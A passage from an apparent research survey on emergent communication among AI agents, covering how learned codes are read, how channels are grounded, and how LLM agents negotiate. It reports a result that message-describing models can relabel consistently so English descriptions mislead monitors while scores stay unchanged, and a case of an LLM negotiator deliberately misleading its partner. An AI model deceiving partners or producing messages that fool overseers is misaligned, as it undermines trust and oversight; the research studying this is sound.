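The attribute code has a topographic similarity of 1, and the mixed code has −0.5. With either code, a listener who has learned all four messages always identifies the object. A listener who has never encountered the blue square can still work out BD from the other three messages if it uses the attribute code, but with the mixed code it cannot tell that A now means blue.

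A code is *compositional* if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts, as in the attribute code. Topographic similarity, the degree to which similar inputs have similar messages, is a rough test of this. A low score is not always a problem, since Ben Zion and colleagues note that people describe even the same picture in very different words.

### Perfect scores without compositional structure

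Neural networks often learn codes that work only for objects they have seen. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a questioner and an answerer that shared a reward. The answerer saw an object with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. The questioner had to report two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, but only it knew which two. Each agent sent one symbol in each of two rounds. The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the 64 objects and tested them on the rest.

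| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round? | Both attributes right, familiar objects | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. This code did not help with objects it had never described. When the questioner had 3 symbols and the answerer had 12, the questioner used its first symbol to identify the pair of attributes. The answerer used its two symbols together to pick one of the 16 possible answers, so neither symbol had a fixed meaning of its own. The researchers had expected one symbol for each attribute and one for each value.

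The agents found a compositional code only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory of the first round. In that setting, the questioner asked about one attribute at a time, and the answerer gave its value. Even in this code, the answerer's symbol 1 meant blue after a question about colour and triangle after a question about shape, so the symbol would have been ambiguous to an observer who ignored the questions.

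The perfect training scores did not reveal these differences, and topographic similarity does not reliably track success either. In the experiment with coloured shapes, the discrimination agents found the target more often than the reconstruction agents, but their topographic similarity was lower (0.09 versus 0.34). An observer cannot work out which symbol goes with which property just from knowing that the score is high or the code is structured.

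### Reading a code after training

Several methods try to find these links by comparing recorded messages with descriptions of the inputs. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, extract rules in four steps:

1. Choose an attribute and group the messages by its value, for example all messages about red objects.
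2. In each group, find the positions that always hold the same symbol.
3. If several positions vary together from group to group, treat them as one pattern.
4. Discard positions that hold the same symbol in every group.

The first test used pictures of two shapes in one of four spatial relations. In one set of runs, seven of the ten positions in each message never changed. In the others, the algorithm found patterns that appeared with filled or unfilled shapes, but none for the spatial relation. The listeners in these runs were right only 23.5 per cent of the time. With photographs of people, animals and round objects, accuracy was about 95 per cent and topographic similarity was close to zero. The algorithm found between 12 and 25 rules for each sender, including a pattern across eight positions that appeared with skateboarding.

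That pattern may depend on something else that photographs of skateboarders have in common, such as concrete. The messages may also carry information for which the algorithm finds no rule. For example, the algorithm would find a rule for shape in the mixed code but none for colour, because no position holds the same symbol for both red objects. A reader who looks at both symbols together can still always tell the colour.

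*Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) pairs symbols with concepts one to one. It counts how often each symbol appears in messages about each concept, then chooses the pairing with the highest total count. The match score is that total divided by the largest it could be, so a perfect match scores 1. In a game with 17 concepts such as "red" and "triangle", one type of agent picked out the right objects with an accuracy of 0.84, but its match score was 0.62, and the algorithm could pair only 10 of the concepts with a symbol. In a harder game with 50 concepts and descriptions that used up to four of them, match scores fell to about 0.24.

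The algorithm returns the best pairing even if no good one exists. In the mixed code, it pairs C with "circle" and D with "square", since each pair appears together twice. A and B each appear once with "red" and once with "blue". The best pairing scores 6 out of 8, or 0.75, and it may pair A with either colour, although A alone carries no information about colour.

*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents CSAR, an algorithm that does not assume each symbol is a word. It finds the string of symbols and the set of concepts with the highest mutual information, records them as a pair, removes them from the data and repeats. In five learned codes, the average string was between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols long, so reading a code one symbol at a time can miss its units. Most strings stood for a single concept or slightly more. The codes also had more synonyms than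 ambiguous strings, probably because ambiguity lowers the agents' reward and synonyms do not.

Nobody knows the true units of a learned code, so Boldt and Mortensen tested CSAR on artificial languages and on English captions of photographs. It matched "cat" with cats and "stop sign" with stop signs, but its weaker matches included "sink" with toothbrushes and "bride" with dining tables and ties. An English speaker can see that these things merely appear in the same photographs, but someone studying a learned code has no such knowledge to rely on.

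Translating whole messages into English requires no list of concepts. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, trained a translation system on messages from referential games and a separate collection of English captions, without pairing the messages with captions. They scored the translations by how many word sequences they shared with human captions of the same pictures (BLEU) and by how well they matched the pictures according to a model trained on images and text (CLIP).

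| Text | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Translations of trained agents' messages, across four games | 6.1 to 9.2 | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| Translations of untrained agents' messages | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Human captions | – | 0.29 |

The trained agents' messages contained information about the pictures, but on the CLIP measure their translations scored less than a third of the way from untrained messages to human captions. The translations tended to capture the main subject but sometimes added something that was not in the picture, such as "and a mouse". The translation system had learned to write text like its training captions, so fluent English is not evidence that the message contained every detail in the translation. Translation quality for a given picture was also uncorrelated between seeds, which fits the failures of separately trained agents in cross-play.

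Levy and colleagues suggest translating the English back into symbols and checking whether the receiver still understands. This would show whether the translation kept the information, but not whether the English words were the right ones. If the system swapped "cat" and "dog" in both directions, the receiver would still get the original message. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved a general version of this for pairs of models in which one describes a language model's internal state in English and the other reconstructs the state from that description. If the describer relabels its messages consistently and the reconstructor undoes the relabelling, every reconstruction score stays the same, but the messages mislead anyone who reads them literally.

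### The observer's list

Nearly all these methods need the observer to decide in advance what the agents could be communicating about. Rule extraction and concept matching need labelled attributes, and CSAR needs meanings that someone has already divided into parts. Even semantic consistency and topographic similarity depend on how the observer chooses to measure the similarity between inputs.

The mixed code shows how much this choice matters. Suppose red circles and blue squares are safe to eat, while red squares and blue circles are poisonous. The first symbol of the mixed code then means "safe" or "poisonous", and the second still gives the shape. If the observer describes the objects by safety and shape instead of colour and shape, the mixed code has a topographic similarity of 1 and the attribute code has −0.5, even though the agents and their messages are the same.

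This difficulty is realistic because agents have reason to divide up the world according to what the listener must do. Chauhan and Bera prove that an optimal message under a tight limit encodes only what the listener must do. Speaker consistency and the causal influence of communication partly avoid the problem, since they compare messages with the agents' own actions. They can show that the first symbol changes whether the listener eats the object, but not why. An observer whose list included only colour and shape might conclude that the first symbol had no fixed meaning, although the listener relies on it to avoid poison.

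## How can designers give a channel meaning in advance?

An observer who assumes the wrong list of attributes can misread a learned code. Designers can prevent some of these misreadings by tying messages to something outside the agents' own conventions, either before training or through an extra training goal. The rules of Hanabi fix the whole literal content of a hint, and off-belief learning teaches agents to rely on that content. The other methods in the table fix less or fix something different.

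| Route | What the designer fixes | What the agents still have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hints that the rules keep true | The literal content of each hint | Which hint to give, and any meaning beyond the literal one |
| Autoencoder | A message must let the sender's own network rebuild what the sender saw | Which symbol stands for what, and how to respond |
| Imitation of a language model | A message should resemble an English sentence written in the same situation | When to speak and how to respond |
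| Labels written by rule | The vocabulary, and the correct description of each observation | How to produce the descriptions and respond to them |
| Contracts | How an accepted message changes everyone's rewards | Which contracts to offer and accept, and how to act under them |

### Messages that rebuild the sender's view

An *autoencoder* is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input into a short code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from that code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, so the code has to keep information about the input. Training needs no labels or reward.

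Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, gave every agent its own autoencoder and used the codes as messages. Each step of a game works as follows:

1. An image network turns the agent's partial view into a list of 128 numbers.
2. The encoder compresses the list into a message of ten bits.
3. The decoder tries to rebuild the 128 numbers from the ten bits, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error.
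4. The agent broadcasts the ten bits, which the others receive at the next step.
5. Each agent's policy network combines the messages with the agent's own view and chooses an action. The task reward trains this network.

Error signals never pass from one agent to another, so the method would suit agents with separate owners, which DIAL does not.

The experiments used three cooperative tasks. In the picture game, two agents each see a photograph from one of ten classes, and both must name the classes after five rounds of messages. In the door game, two agents in a grid earn a reward only if the red door opens before the blue one. In the search game, three agents look for a goal in a 15 × 15 grid, and each sees only a 7 × 7 area around itself. The table gives averages over ten seeds, with 100 games for each.

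| Messages | Picture game, reward | Door game, reward | Search game, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Learned from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Learned from reward, with signalling and listening bonuses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoder code | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |
| The policy network's full internal state | 0.346 | 0.912 | 111.1 |

The bonuses come from Eccles and colleagues. In the picture game, the reward is 0.5 for each correct label, so a score of 0.348 means the agents named about 35 per cent of the classes correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was low, but ten bits from an autoencoder worked as well as the sender's entire internal state.

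Lin and colleagues then let the task reward train the choice of message as well, starting from the autoencoder's representation. Scores fell in the picture and door games and stayed about the same in the search game. Neither longer training nor alternating between the two goals helped. The researchers suspect that using the reward to train messages brought back the joint exploration problem.

### When separate encoders are enough

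Neither agent gains anything by starting to communicate alone, as the formula for two leans showed. An autoencoder gives the sender a strong lean that does not depend on the listener's behaviour, much as a script did for the engineered sender in Chauhan and Bera's experiments. The listener then has an ordinary learning problem, because the messages already vary with what the sender sees.

The agents can use different symbols for the same thing, because the listener's network receives the messages side by side and can learn to interpret each partner's messages separately. The team has a common language only in the sense that each member can understand every other member.

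Relabelling the symbols consistently leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so separately trained teams can learn different codes, and an agent from one team can't read another's messages. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) shows the same problem in image autoencoders, where joining an encoder to a decoder from another training run produced the wrong pictures. Describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors, instead of by the encoder's own coordinates cut the error by up to a factor of 100. The similarities still match if two encoders arrange the same inputs in the same pattern but rotate it differently. Both sides must use the same anchors, so agents that haven't trained together need to agree on some examples before they can communicate.

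Other researchers try to make the agents' codes more alike during training. In *contrastive* training, each agent learns to send messages similar to those its teammates send at about the same time, on the reasoning that they are all observing parts of the same situation. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) paired agents trained with different seeds and different methods, without retraining them. Agents from different methods performed very badly together. Contrastive training gave the best results among agents that shared a method, although the paper describes its results as "far from optimal".

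Lin and colleagues also list as limits that their agents all had the same architecture, shared a goal, and broadcast what they saw indiscriminately. In a bargaining game, describing everything would reveal an agent's private values to its opponent, so the selfish bargainer had good reason to hide its proposals.

### English borrowed from a language model

English sentences already have meanings that every training run can share. In *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) collected English messages from teams of GPT-4 agents playing a text version of each task. The agents were given the general rules but no advice on how to cooperate. The researchers recorded what each agent saw, did and wrote, which gave about 1,900 to 2,550 records per task. They then turned each message into 256 numbers using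 an embedding model, which gives similar lists of numbers to sentences with similar meanings.

Reinforcement learners next played the original task and sent each other lists of 256 numbers. If a learner's observation and action matched a record, training added a language loss:

1 − cos(*c*, *h*)

Here *c* is the learner's message and *h* is the embedding of the recorded sentence. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A weight λ sets how much this loss counts relative to the task reward. To read a message, a person looks up the recorded sentence whose embedding is most similar to it.

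In one task, three predators searched a 5 × 5 grid for a motionless prey, seeing either the neighbouring squares or only their own. In the other, three specialists with different tools had to find and defuse five bombs. The language-trained agents did about as well as autoencoder agents in the predator tasks and finished the bomb task faster than any rival method. They may have learned more from the loss than how to communicate, because the records pair each message with an action by a player that already understood the task.

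The messages could also be understood in situations without a record, as long as most situations had one. On a 10 × 10 grid, the average cosine similarity between messages and suitable English sentences in these situations was 0.67 when records covered 75 per cent of situations and 0.19 when they covered 25 per cent.

Li and colleagues tested how trained agents work with an unfamiliar partner by teaming two of them with one GPT-4 agent. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, where fewer is better.

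| Trained agents in the team | Predators see neighbouring squares | Predators see only their own square | Bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-trained | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Autoencoder | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| No messages | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

Each average covers only 24 games with widely varying lengths. The language-trained agents clearly outperformed the silent ones in the second and third columns, but their differences from the autoencoder agents are small enough to be due to chance. The autoencoder agents did well with the bombs even though GPT-4 could not decode their messages, perhaps because the two trained agents could still decode each other's.

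In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined the autoencoder, the English records and contrastive training. When predators saw only their own square, the combined method took 8.7 steps on average, compared with 10.8 for language training alone and 10.6 for the autoencoder alone. Removing the English records added less than two steps but reduced the messages' overlap with English sentences (BLEU) from 0.65 to 0.04. With a GPT-4 partner, the combined method needed 14.2 steps in this task. The paper's figures for the older methods with that partner are nearly identical to those of Li and colleagues, so they add little independent evidence.

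### Labels written by rule

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the language model with a short program they call an oracle, which turns any observation into a correct description using a tiny vocabulary. For a task in which four predators hunt two prey, the words are "prey", "north", "south", "east", "west" and "center".

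The agents use the task reward to learn how to act. At the same time, they learn to *caption*, which means producing the oracle's words for what they see, and to match descriptions to situations so that they can interpret the words they receive. The language training adjusts the same networks that process the agents' observations, so it can change how an agent perceives its surroundings as well as how it talks.

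Across five tasks with seven runs each, these agents outperformed agents with an ordinary learned code, agents with an autoencoder and agents trained to imitate English embeddings. They sent an average of 1.19 words per message. The researchers then separated the language lessons from the communication:

- Agents that sent their own descriptions did about as well as agents whose messages came straight from the oracle, so they had learned the language properly.
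- Agents that had the language lessons but no channel beat silent agents without the lessons. Some of the improvement therefore came from better perception, and a comparison with silent agents would wrongly credit all of it to the messages.
- Agents that sent their raw observations did worse than all the agents that communicated in language, although raw observations contain more information.

Toquebiau and colleagues also built teams of four from up to four training runs and tested each combination in 25,000 games. Success fell only moderately for teams that used the oracle's language, and fell further for teams that used autoencoders or imitated English embeddings. Many labellings would work equally well, but the captioning training leads every run to the same one.

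Imitation did poorly, and in one task the imitators did no better than silent agents. Li and colleagues' method may work better than these results suggest, because the imitators here had only four numbers per message instead of 256.

People can also use the vocabulary to influence the agents. The researchers put trained agents in an empty grid and inserted messages by hand. "Prey north" made the agents more likely to move north, and the other directions had similar effects, although the effect of "prey west" was less clear because these agents already tended to move west.

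### Messages that change the rewards

A designer can also fix the consequences of a message rather than what it says about the world, as with the enforceable proposals in the bargaining game. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) tested this in *Get It in Writing* with contracts that transfer reward from one agent to another. They illustrate it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Under their contract, a player who defects transfers 1.5 points to the other. If both defect, the transfers cancel. The table gives one player's payoffs.

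| Own choice | Partner cooperates, no contract | Partner defects, no contract | Partner cooperates, contract | Partner defects, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |

With the contract, cooperating gives a player a higher score whether the other player cooperates or defects. Any fine above 1 point would have the same effect, because defecting without a contract gains a player 1 point. Each player expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it, so both have reason to sign.

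In the experiments, one agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if every other agent accepts. The agents can still act as they like, but the payments happen automatically, so no agent can break the contract. The proposal is a single number. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, the number is the payment an agent receives for each piece of waste it removes, between 0 and 0.2, and the other agents split the cost. In a traffic game, an ambulance loses 100 points per step while the cars ahead lose only 1, so it offers to pay them to let it go first.

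Christoffersen and colleagues trained teams of two, four and eight agents on five such games, with five runs for each setting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts cooperated fully at every team size. Eight agents earn a combined reward of 64 this way, compared with 8 if all defect. Agents that learned separately without contracts ended up defecting, as did agents that could only make gifts. A gift does not commit anyone in advance, so it does not change which choices are in a selfish agent's interest.

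Cleanup with four or eight agents was harder because the agents had to learn how to play under each contract while also learning which contracts to offer. A promising contract could look bad because no agent yet knew how to respond to it. The researchers therefore used random contracts for the first nine tenths of training, then froze the agents' play and taught them only to propose and accept contracts. In almost all of the complex games, agents trained this way matched or beat a single controller trained to run the whole team. The exception was a two-agent game with enough apples for both, where there was little conflict to resolve.

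Contracts can make cooperation worthwhile and still divide the gains unfairly. Suppose the proposer in the Prisoner's Dilemma also charges a signing fee of 1 point. The partner then gets −2 whether it signs or not, and the proposer gets 0 if the partner signs. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that the combined reward is as high as possible in every equilibrium where no agent relies on empty threats, provided that a single agent proposes contracts, all agents see the full state, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. But the proposer keeps the whole gain. If several agents can make proposals, the combined reward may fall short of the maximum.

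In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), agents instead learn to propose joint plans of action. A plan binds them only if all of them commit to it, and otherwise each acts as it likes. Designers don't have to write a payment formula for each game, but a plan without payments has to benefit everyone, because no selfish agent would commit to cleaning a river while the others ate the apples.

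### What it costs to fix the meaning

An autoencoder encodes whatever most reduces the reconstruction error, which may not be what the listener needs. Suppose a sender has one bit to describe a background whose brightness is −3 or 3 and a door whose state is −1 (closed) or 1 (open), all equally likely and independent. If the bit gives the brightness, the average squared error is 1. If it gives the state of the door, the error is 9. The autoencoder will therefore encode the brightness, and a listener waiting to go through the door learns nothing about whether it is open. Lin and colleagues' training may reduce this problem, because the task reward also trains the image network whose output their agents reconstruct. A wider channel would help too, but the listener would then have to find the useful part of a longer message, which may be why raw observations did badly as messages.

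English embeddings require much larger messages. By Du and colleagues' count, Li and colleagues' messages take 8,192 bits per step, compared with 24 for the autoencoder and 32 for the combined method. These messages may also carry information that is missing from the English sentence a person looks up. Du and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.82 between the messages and their English targets in one task. A message with that cosine still has about 57 per cent of its length in directions unrelated to the target, and the agents could use those directions to convey something else. Raising the weight λ would leave less room for this, but Li and colleagues found that the agents failed to learn the task when it was too high.

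Rule-written labels are easy to produce and leave no such room, but they can express only the distinctions their author thought of. The predators' vocabulary has nine possible locations (the centre, four directions and four combinations such as "north east") for a grid of 324 squares, so each location covers 36 squares on average. That may be enough for a hunter who can look around on arrival, but not for a task where one square is safe and the next is not. An observer who lists attributes after training can also miss some, but when the author of the labels misses one, the agents can't talk about it.

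All these training goals act mainly on the sender. An autoencoder makes positive signalling almost certain, because the observation cannot be rebuilt from a message that contains no information about it, but it does not make other agents listen. In the door game, the evidence that agents listened is that their reward rose when they had a channel. This evidence would be weaker in a task where the extra goal also improved perception, as the language lessons did, because better perception could also raise the reward.

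In *Emergent Communication with World Models*, Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020) train the listener to predict, from the message, what it will see later in the game. The listener then acts on the prediction much as if it had seen those things itself. They object to bonuses for influence because these push a listener to change its behaviour at once, which turns messages into commands, whereas people take in a great deal of news without acting on it immediately. They tested their method in a maze with two corridors, one of which held a flag. The listener had time to search only one, so without messages it could expect to succeed half the time.

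With short corridors, the predicting listener did about as well as an ordinary one, and the researchers report a larger advantage with longer corridors. They ran each experiment at least three times. The speaker needed its own training goal, similar to an autoencoder's. Without it, agents failed to develop a useful code even when the listener only had to guess the corridor. The method also assumes that objects stay in place and that the speaker is trustworthy. If the speaker gained from sending the listener down the wrong corridor, the listener would learn to predict a flag that was not there.

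## Does natural language give AI agents a grounded channel?

Language models learn from text how people use words, so agents built from them can discuss a task that neither has seen before. No designer has to write labels or train an autoencoder to connect the word "stone" with stone. The words in a natural language channel therefore refer to things, but cheap talk in English still doesn't bind speakers to what they say or let listeners verify it. Listeners may have other reasons to believe a message, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a reliable record, extended conversation, reputation and repeated dealings. Yao and colleagues' negotiation game provides some of these, since each game lasts four rounds.

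### What talking adds

In each round, two agents share a new supply of resources, for example ten wood, ten stone and six gold. Each agent has a budget of 18, and wood, stone and gold cost 1, 1.5 and 3 per unit. Each also has three private projects that turn particular mixes of resources into points. After talking, the agents buy at the same time, and both earn nothing if their orders exceed the supply. Each then sees what the other bought but not what the other earned.

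The researchers measured how much the agents' goals conflict by dividing the best joint reward by the sum of what each agent could earn with the pool to itself. A ratio of 1.0 means both agents can get their best result at once, while 0.5 means their best joint reward is half that sum. The table compares pairs that talked with pairs that bought without talking. Each pair was two copies of the same model.

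| Measure | Conflicting goals (0.5), silent | Conflicting goals, talking | Compatible goals (1.0), silent | Compatible goals, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | 18.0% | 63.2% | 56.8% | 87.2% |
| Rounds within the supply | 21.8% | 69.5% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| Rounds that reached the maximum | 7.5% | 33.0% | 39.7% | 70.2% |

Talk helps even when agents' goals are compatible. Each agent may have several plans that give it its best result, but some combinations of these plans would exceed the supply, so the agents have to choose plans that work together.

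Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games with messages. The study used only scenarios that every model had solved alone, on its first attempt, when it could see both agents' projects, so weak arithmetic does not explain why pairs missed the best plan. When goals conflict, self-interest might explain it, because the best joint plan can require one agent to accept much less and each agent was instructed to maximize its own reward. When goals are compatible, neither agent has to give anything up, yet pairs that could talk still missed the best plan in about 30 per cent of rounds.

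Different models communicated successfully when paired, whereas reinforcement learners with private codes often do no better than guessing in cross-play. Under strong conflict, Sonnet paired with GPT-5 mini earned 79.8 per cent of the maximum, compared with 63.7 per cent for Sonnet paired with itself and 68.2 per cent for GPT-5 mini paired with itself.

### How agreements fail

Yao and colleagues identify four kinds of failure. The first is a lack of shared history. In half the games, the researchers erased one agent's memory after each round, as if a stranger had replaced it. In those games, the share of rounds that reached the maximum was 7.7 percentage points lower for Qwen and 6.3 lower for GPT-5 mini. Sonnet did slightly better with strangers, perhaps because it usually used all its messages while the other two often decided early.

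Shared history can also hurt performance, because agents stick to early plans. Pairs repeated their purchases 29.2 per cent of the time after a round that earned something but less than it could have, and almost never after a round that exceeded the supply. Barrett's urn learners similarly got stuck in partial codes.

Agents also settle for equal splits. In one round, both wanted six of the ten units of stone. One explained that six would let it run a project twice, for 18 points, but they settled on five each, which is enough for only one run. Pairs asked for equal amounts of a resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the maximum.

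The last failure is that agents lose track of what they agreed. In one game, an agent proposed to take two stone and eight wood, leaving eight stone and two wood, and its partner accepted. When the proposer came to buy, it mentioned its partner's stone "as discussed" in its private reasoning, but not the wood. It ordered all ten units of wood so that it could run its best project twice. Together they ordered twelve units, more than the ten available, so both got nothing.

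The researchers had a language model label the transcripts. It found broken agreements in 17.1 per cent of all rounds and 41.7 per cent of the rounds in which purchases exceeded the supply, though its labels matched human readers' labels only moderately well. Agents had little to gain by cheating in these cases, because if an agreement uses up the whole supply and one side keeps to it, any extra purchase by the other cancels the round. Forgetting or poor planning is therefore a likelier cause than deceit, but some agents did mislead on purpose. One wrote privately that its partner had lied and could not be trusted, announced that it was leaning towards fiber, and bought mostly silicon. The prompt may have encouraged this, because the sample of private reasoning shown to the agents included the sentence "I should bluff."

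### Letting both agents see everything

To find out how much of the problem came from hidden information, the researchers ran 120 games in which both agents could see all the projects before they talked. They paired Qwen with GPT-5 mini. Among pairs of different models, only Qwen with Sonnet had done worse.

| Measure | Private projects | Visible projects |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that exceeded the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
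| Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds that reached the maximum | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with conflicting beliefs about the task | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Equal splits that fell short of the maximum | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Repeats of a purchase that could have been better | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with a broken agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

When projects were visible, the agents' claims about their needs could be checked, and misunderstandings almost disappeared. Agents still broke agreements about as often as before, and pairs repeated mediocre plans twice as often.

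Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly struggle to form a joint plan and carry it out, and they propose giving agents support for keeping commitments. Testing two kinds of support could show why agreements break. A reminder of the agreed quantities at the moment of purchase should help if agents forget what they agreed, whereas only something like an enforceable contract would help if they defect. The researchers tested neither.

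### Evidence from newer models

Yao and colleagues did not test the most capable models available at the time, and developers have released stronger ones since, but later studies have not found that the problem has gone away. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of agents from two model families negotiated over several issues, with each agent's preferences hidden from the other. They reached a deal in 96.2 per cent of 160 negotiations, but only 0.7 per cent of deals were efficient, meaning that no other deal would have made one side better off without hurting the other. In 76.6 per cent of deals, the agents failed to get the best outcome on the one issue where they wanted the same thing. A deal picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have done as well on both measures.

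Agents can also agree with each other and be wrong about the task. *PARLEY* (2026) gave pairs of agents cooperative puzzles in which each held part of the information. In one puzzle, a checking tool reported a remaining difference between two grids, but both agents declared that the grids matched and blamed the tool. The study attributes 17.4 per cent of failures to poor grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense, such as descriptions too vague for the partner to use.

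More capable models do not reliably do better. In the game with the pet and the light, Hayler and colleagues found that small models such as Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the barrier, which is the best choice with a stranger, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal it saw. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the barrier more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

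### Symbols that are not quite empty

A symbol with no assigned meaning may still have associations for a language model. When Hayler and colleagues asked models to write their strategies as programs, many paired options in alphabetical order. In one small hinting game, programs from different models almost always matched A with 1 and C with 2, so they could cooperate without any prior interaction. The same approach failed in the pet game, where some programs put "on" before "off" and used "on" for the cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and used "off" for the cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

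In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents to send each other ten numbers before choosing whether to cooperate, without saying what the numbers meant. They tested GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 in four simple games. In single-round play, GPT-4o's most common number was 5 in one game, 3 in another, 4 in a third and 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which in each game is what each player gets if both cooperate. Sending that number could be a proposal to cooperate, but the agents may only have copied a prominent number from the payoff table. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0 was almost as common, and 0 is the penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperates.

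The researchers then tested whether agents' choices depended on the numbers they received. Numbers from a random number generator had a detectable effect in none of 53 cases, and numbers that agents wrote as messages had a detectable effect in 21 of 60. Selfish bargainers trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, ignored their symbols. But numbers that agents wrote when asked only for random output had an effect in 23 of 57 cases, so numbers can affect a choice even when the sender does not intend to communicate. Echoing may also explain some of the dependence. The second agent wrote its numbers after seeing the first agent's, and if it echoed them, the first agent's choice could correlate with the numbers it received without being influenced by them.

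The effects on cooperation also varied by model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 2 per cent of the time after talking in English and 53 per cent after exchanging numbers, whereas selfish pairs of GPT-4o cooperated more after talking in English.

### Building a code with a notebook

Language models can also develop a code from scratch. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of gpt-5.4-mini play 200 rounds of a version of Lewis's game. The game has eight objects that differ in colour, shape and size. In each round, both agents see four of them, and the sender, which knows the target, sends a short string of letters. The receiver picks an object, and both agents then learn the answer. Random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

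The models' weights do not change, so each agent can learn the code only from the text of its prompt. Every agent saw the last 20 rounds, and some also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote every round. Unlike the urn learners, these agents started with instructions for a convention, since the prompt told the sender to reuse its codes and to use a different code for each object. The table gives average accuracy in the last 50 rounds.

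| Possible messages | Runs | With notebook | Without notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| 25 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.747 |
| 64 | 3 | 0.760 | 0.580 |

With eight messages, just enough for the eight objects, runs either did fairly well or stayed at 0.56 or below, so the tight channel did not reliably produce an efficient code. Talebirad and colleagues explain the split by early clashes, in which the sender uses one message for two objects. The sender can move one of the objects to an unused message if there are spare ones, but with only eight, both agents have to settle on the one message that the clash left unused.

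Spare messages make it easier to fix a clash. If a sender uses seven messages for eight objects, two objects share a message. The sender can move one of them to a message chosen at random, which will be unused one time in eight if there are eight messages, and 18 times in 25 if there are 25. Otherwise, the object still shares a message. Barrett's urn learners also benefited from a spare signal.

Clashes probably don't account for the whole loss. If the eight objects shared four messages in pairs, a receiver that knew the code would still be right about 79 per cent of the time, because the other object with the same message is among the candidates only three times in seven. The average was only 0.54, so the codes were probably also unstable. Receivers decoded almost as well as the messages allowed, so the problem probably lay with the senders.

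### Convention drift

The senders' notebooks show what Talebirad and colleagues call *convention drift*, in which a sender reassigns an established message to a different object, making the receiver's past experience misleading. In a test with 27 possible messages, pairs with notebooks scored 0.767 in rounds 101 to 150 but only 0.653 in the last 50. Their prompts stayed about the same length, so an overloaded context does not explain the fall.

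Keeping old entries unchanged did not solve the problem. In the same test, agents that stored their code in a list of ten slots, where each entry stayed until they edited it, finished at 0.527 because outdated entries piled up and contradicted each other. When both agents read a public table that the game compiled from successful rounds, they finished at 0.827. That table is a form of common ground that neither agent can rewrite, but it also does part of the agents' work. The researchers suggest telling senders to treat established codes as permanent, but they have not tried this.

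With 64 messages, seeing more history did not make up for lacking a notebook. Agents without a notebook scored 0.52 whether they saw the last 20 rounds or the last 40, while agents with one scored 0.94 when they saw only the last ten. These figures come from single runs, and the whole study used one model. Most agents treated the code as a list of separate labels instead of giving each position in the message its own meaning. Topographic similarity averaged between 0.10 and 0.38 in the settings in the table.

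### Certifying a shared vocabulary

Agents that start with English can disagree about a word without noticing. One may tell another to flag "high-risk" cases and mean any cause for concern, while the other flags only severe ones. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose testing each term before agents rely on it:

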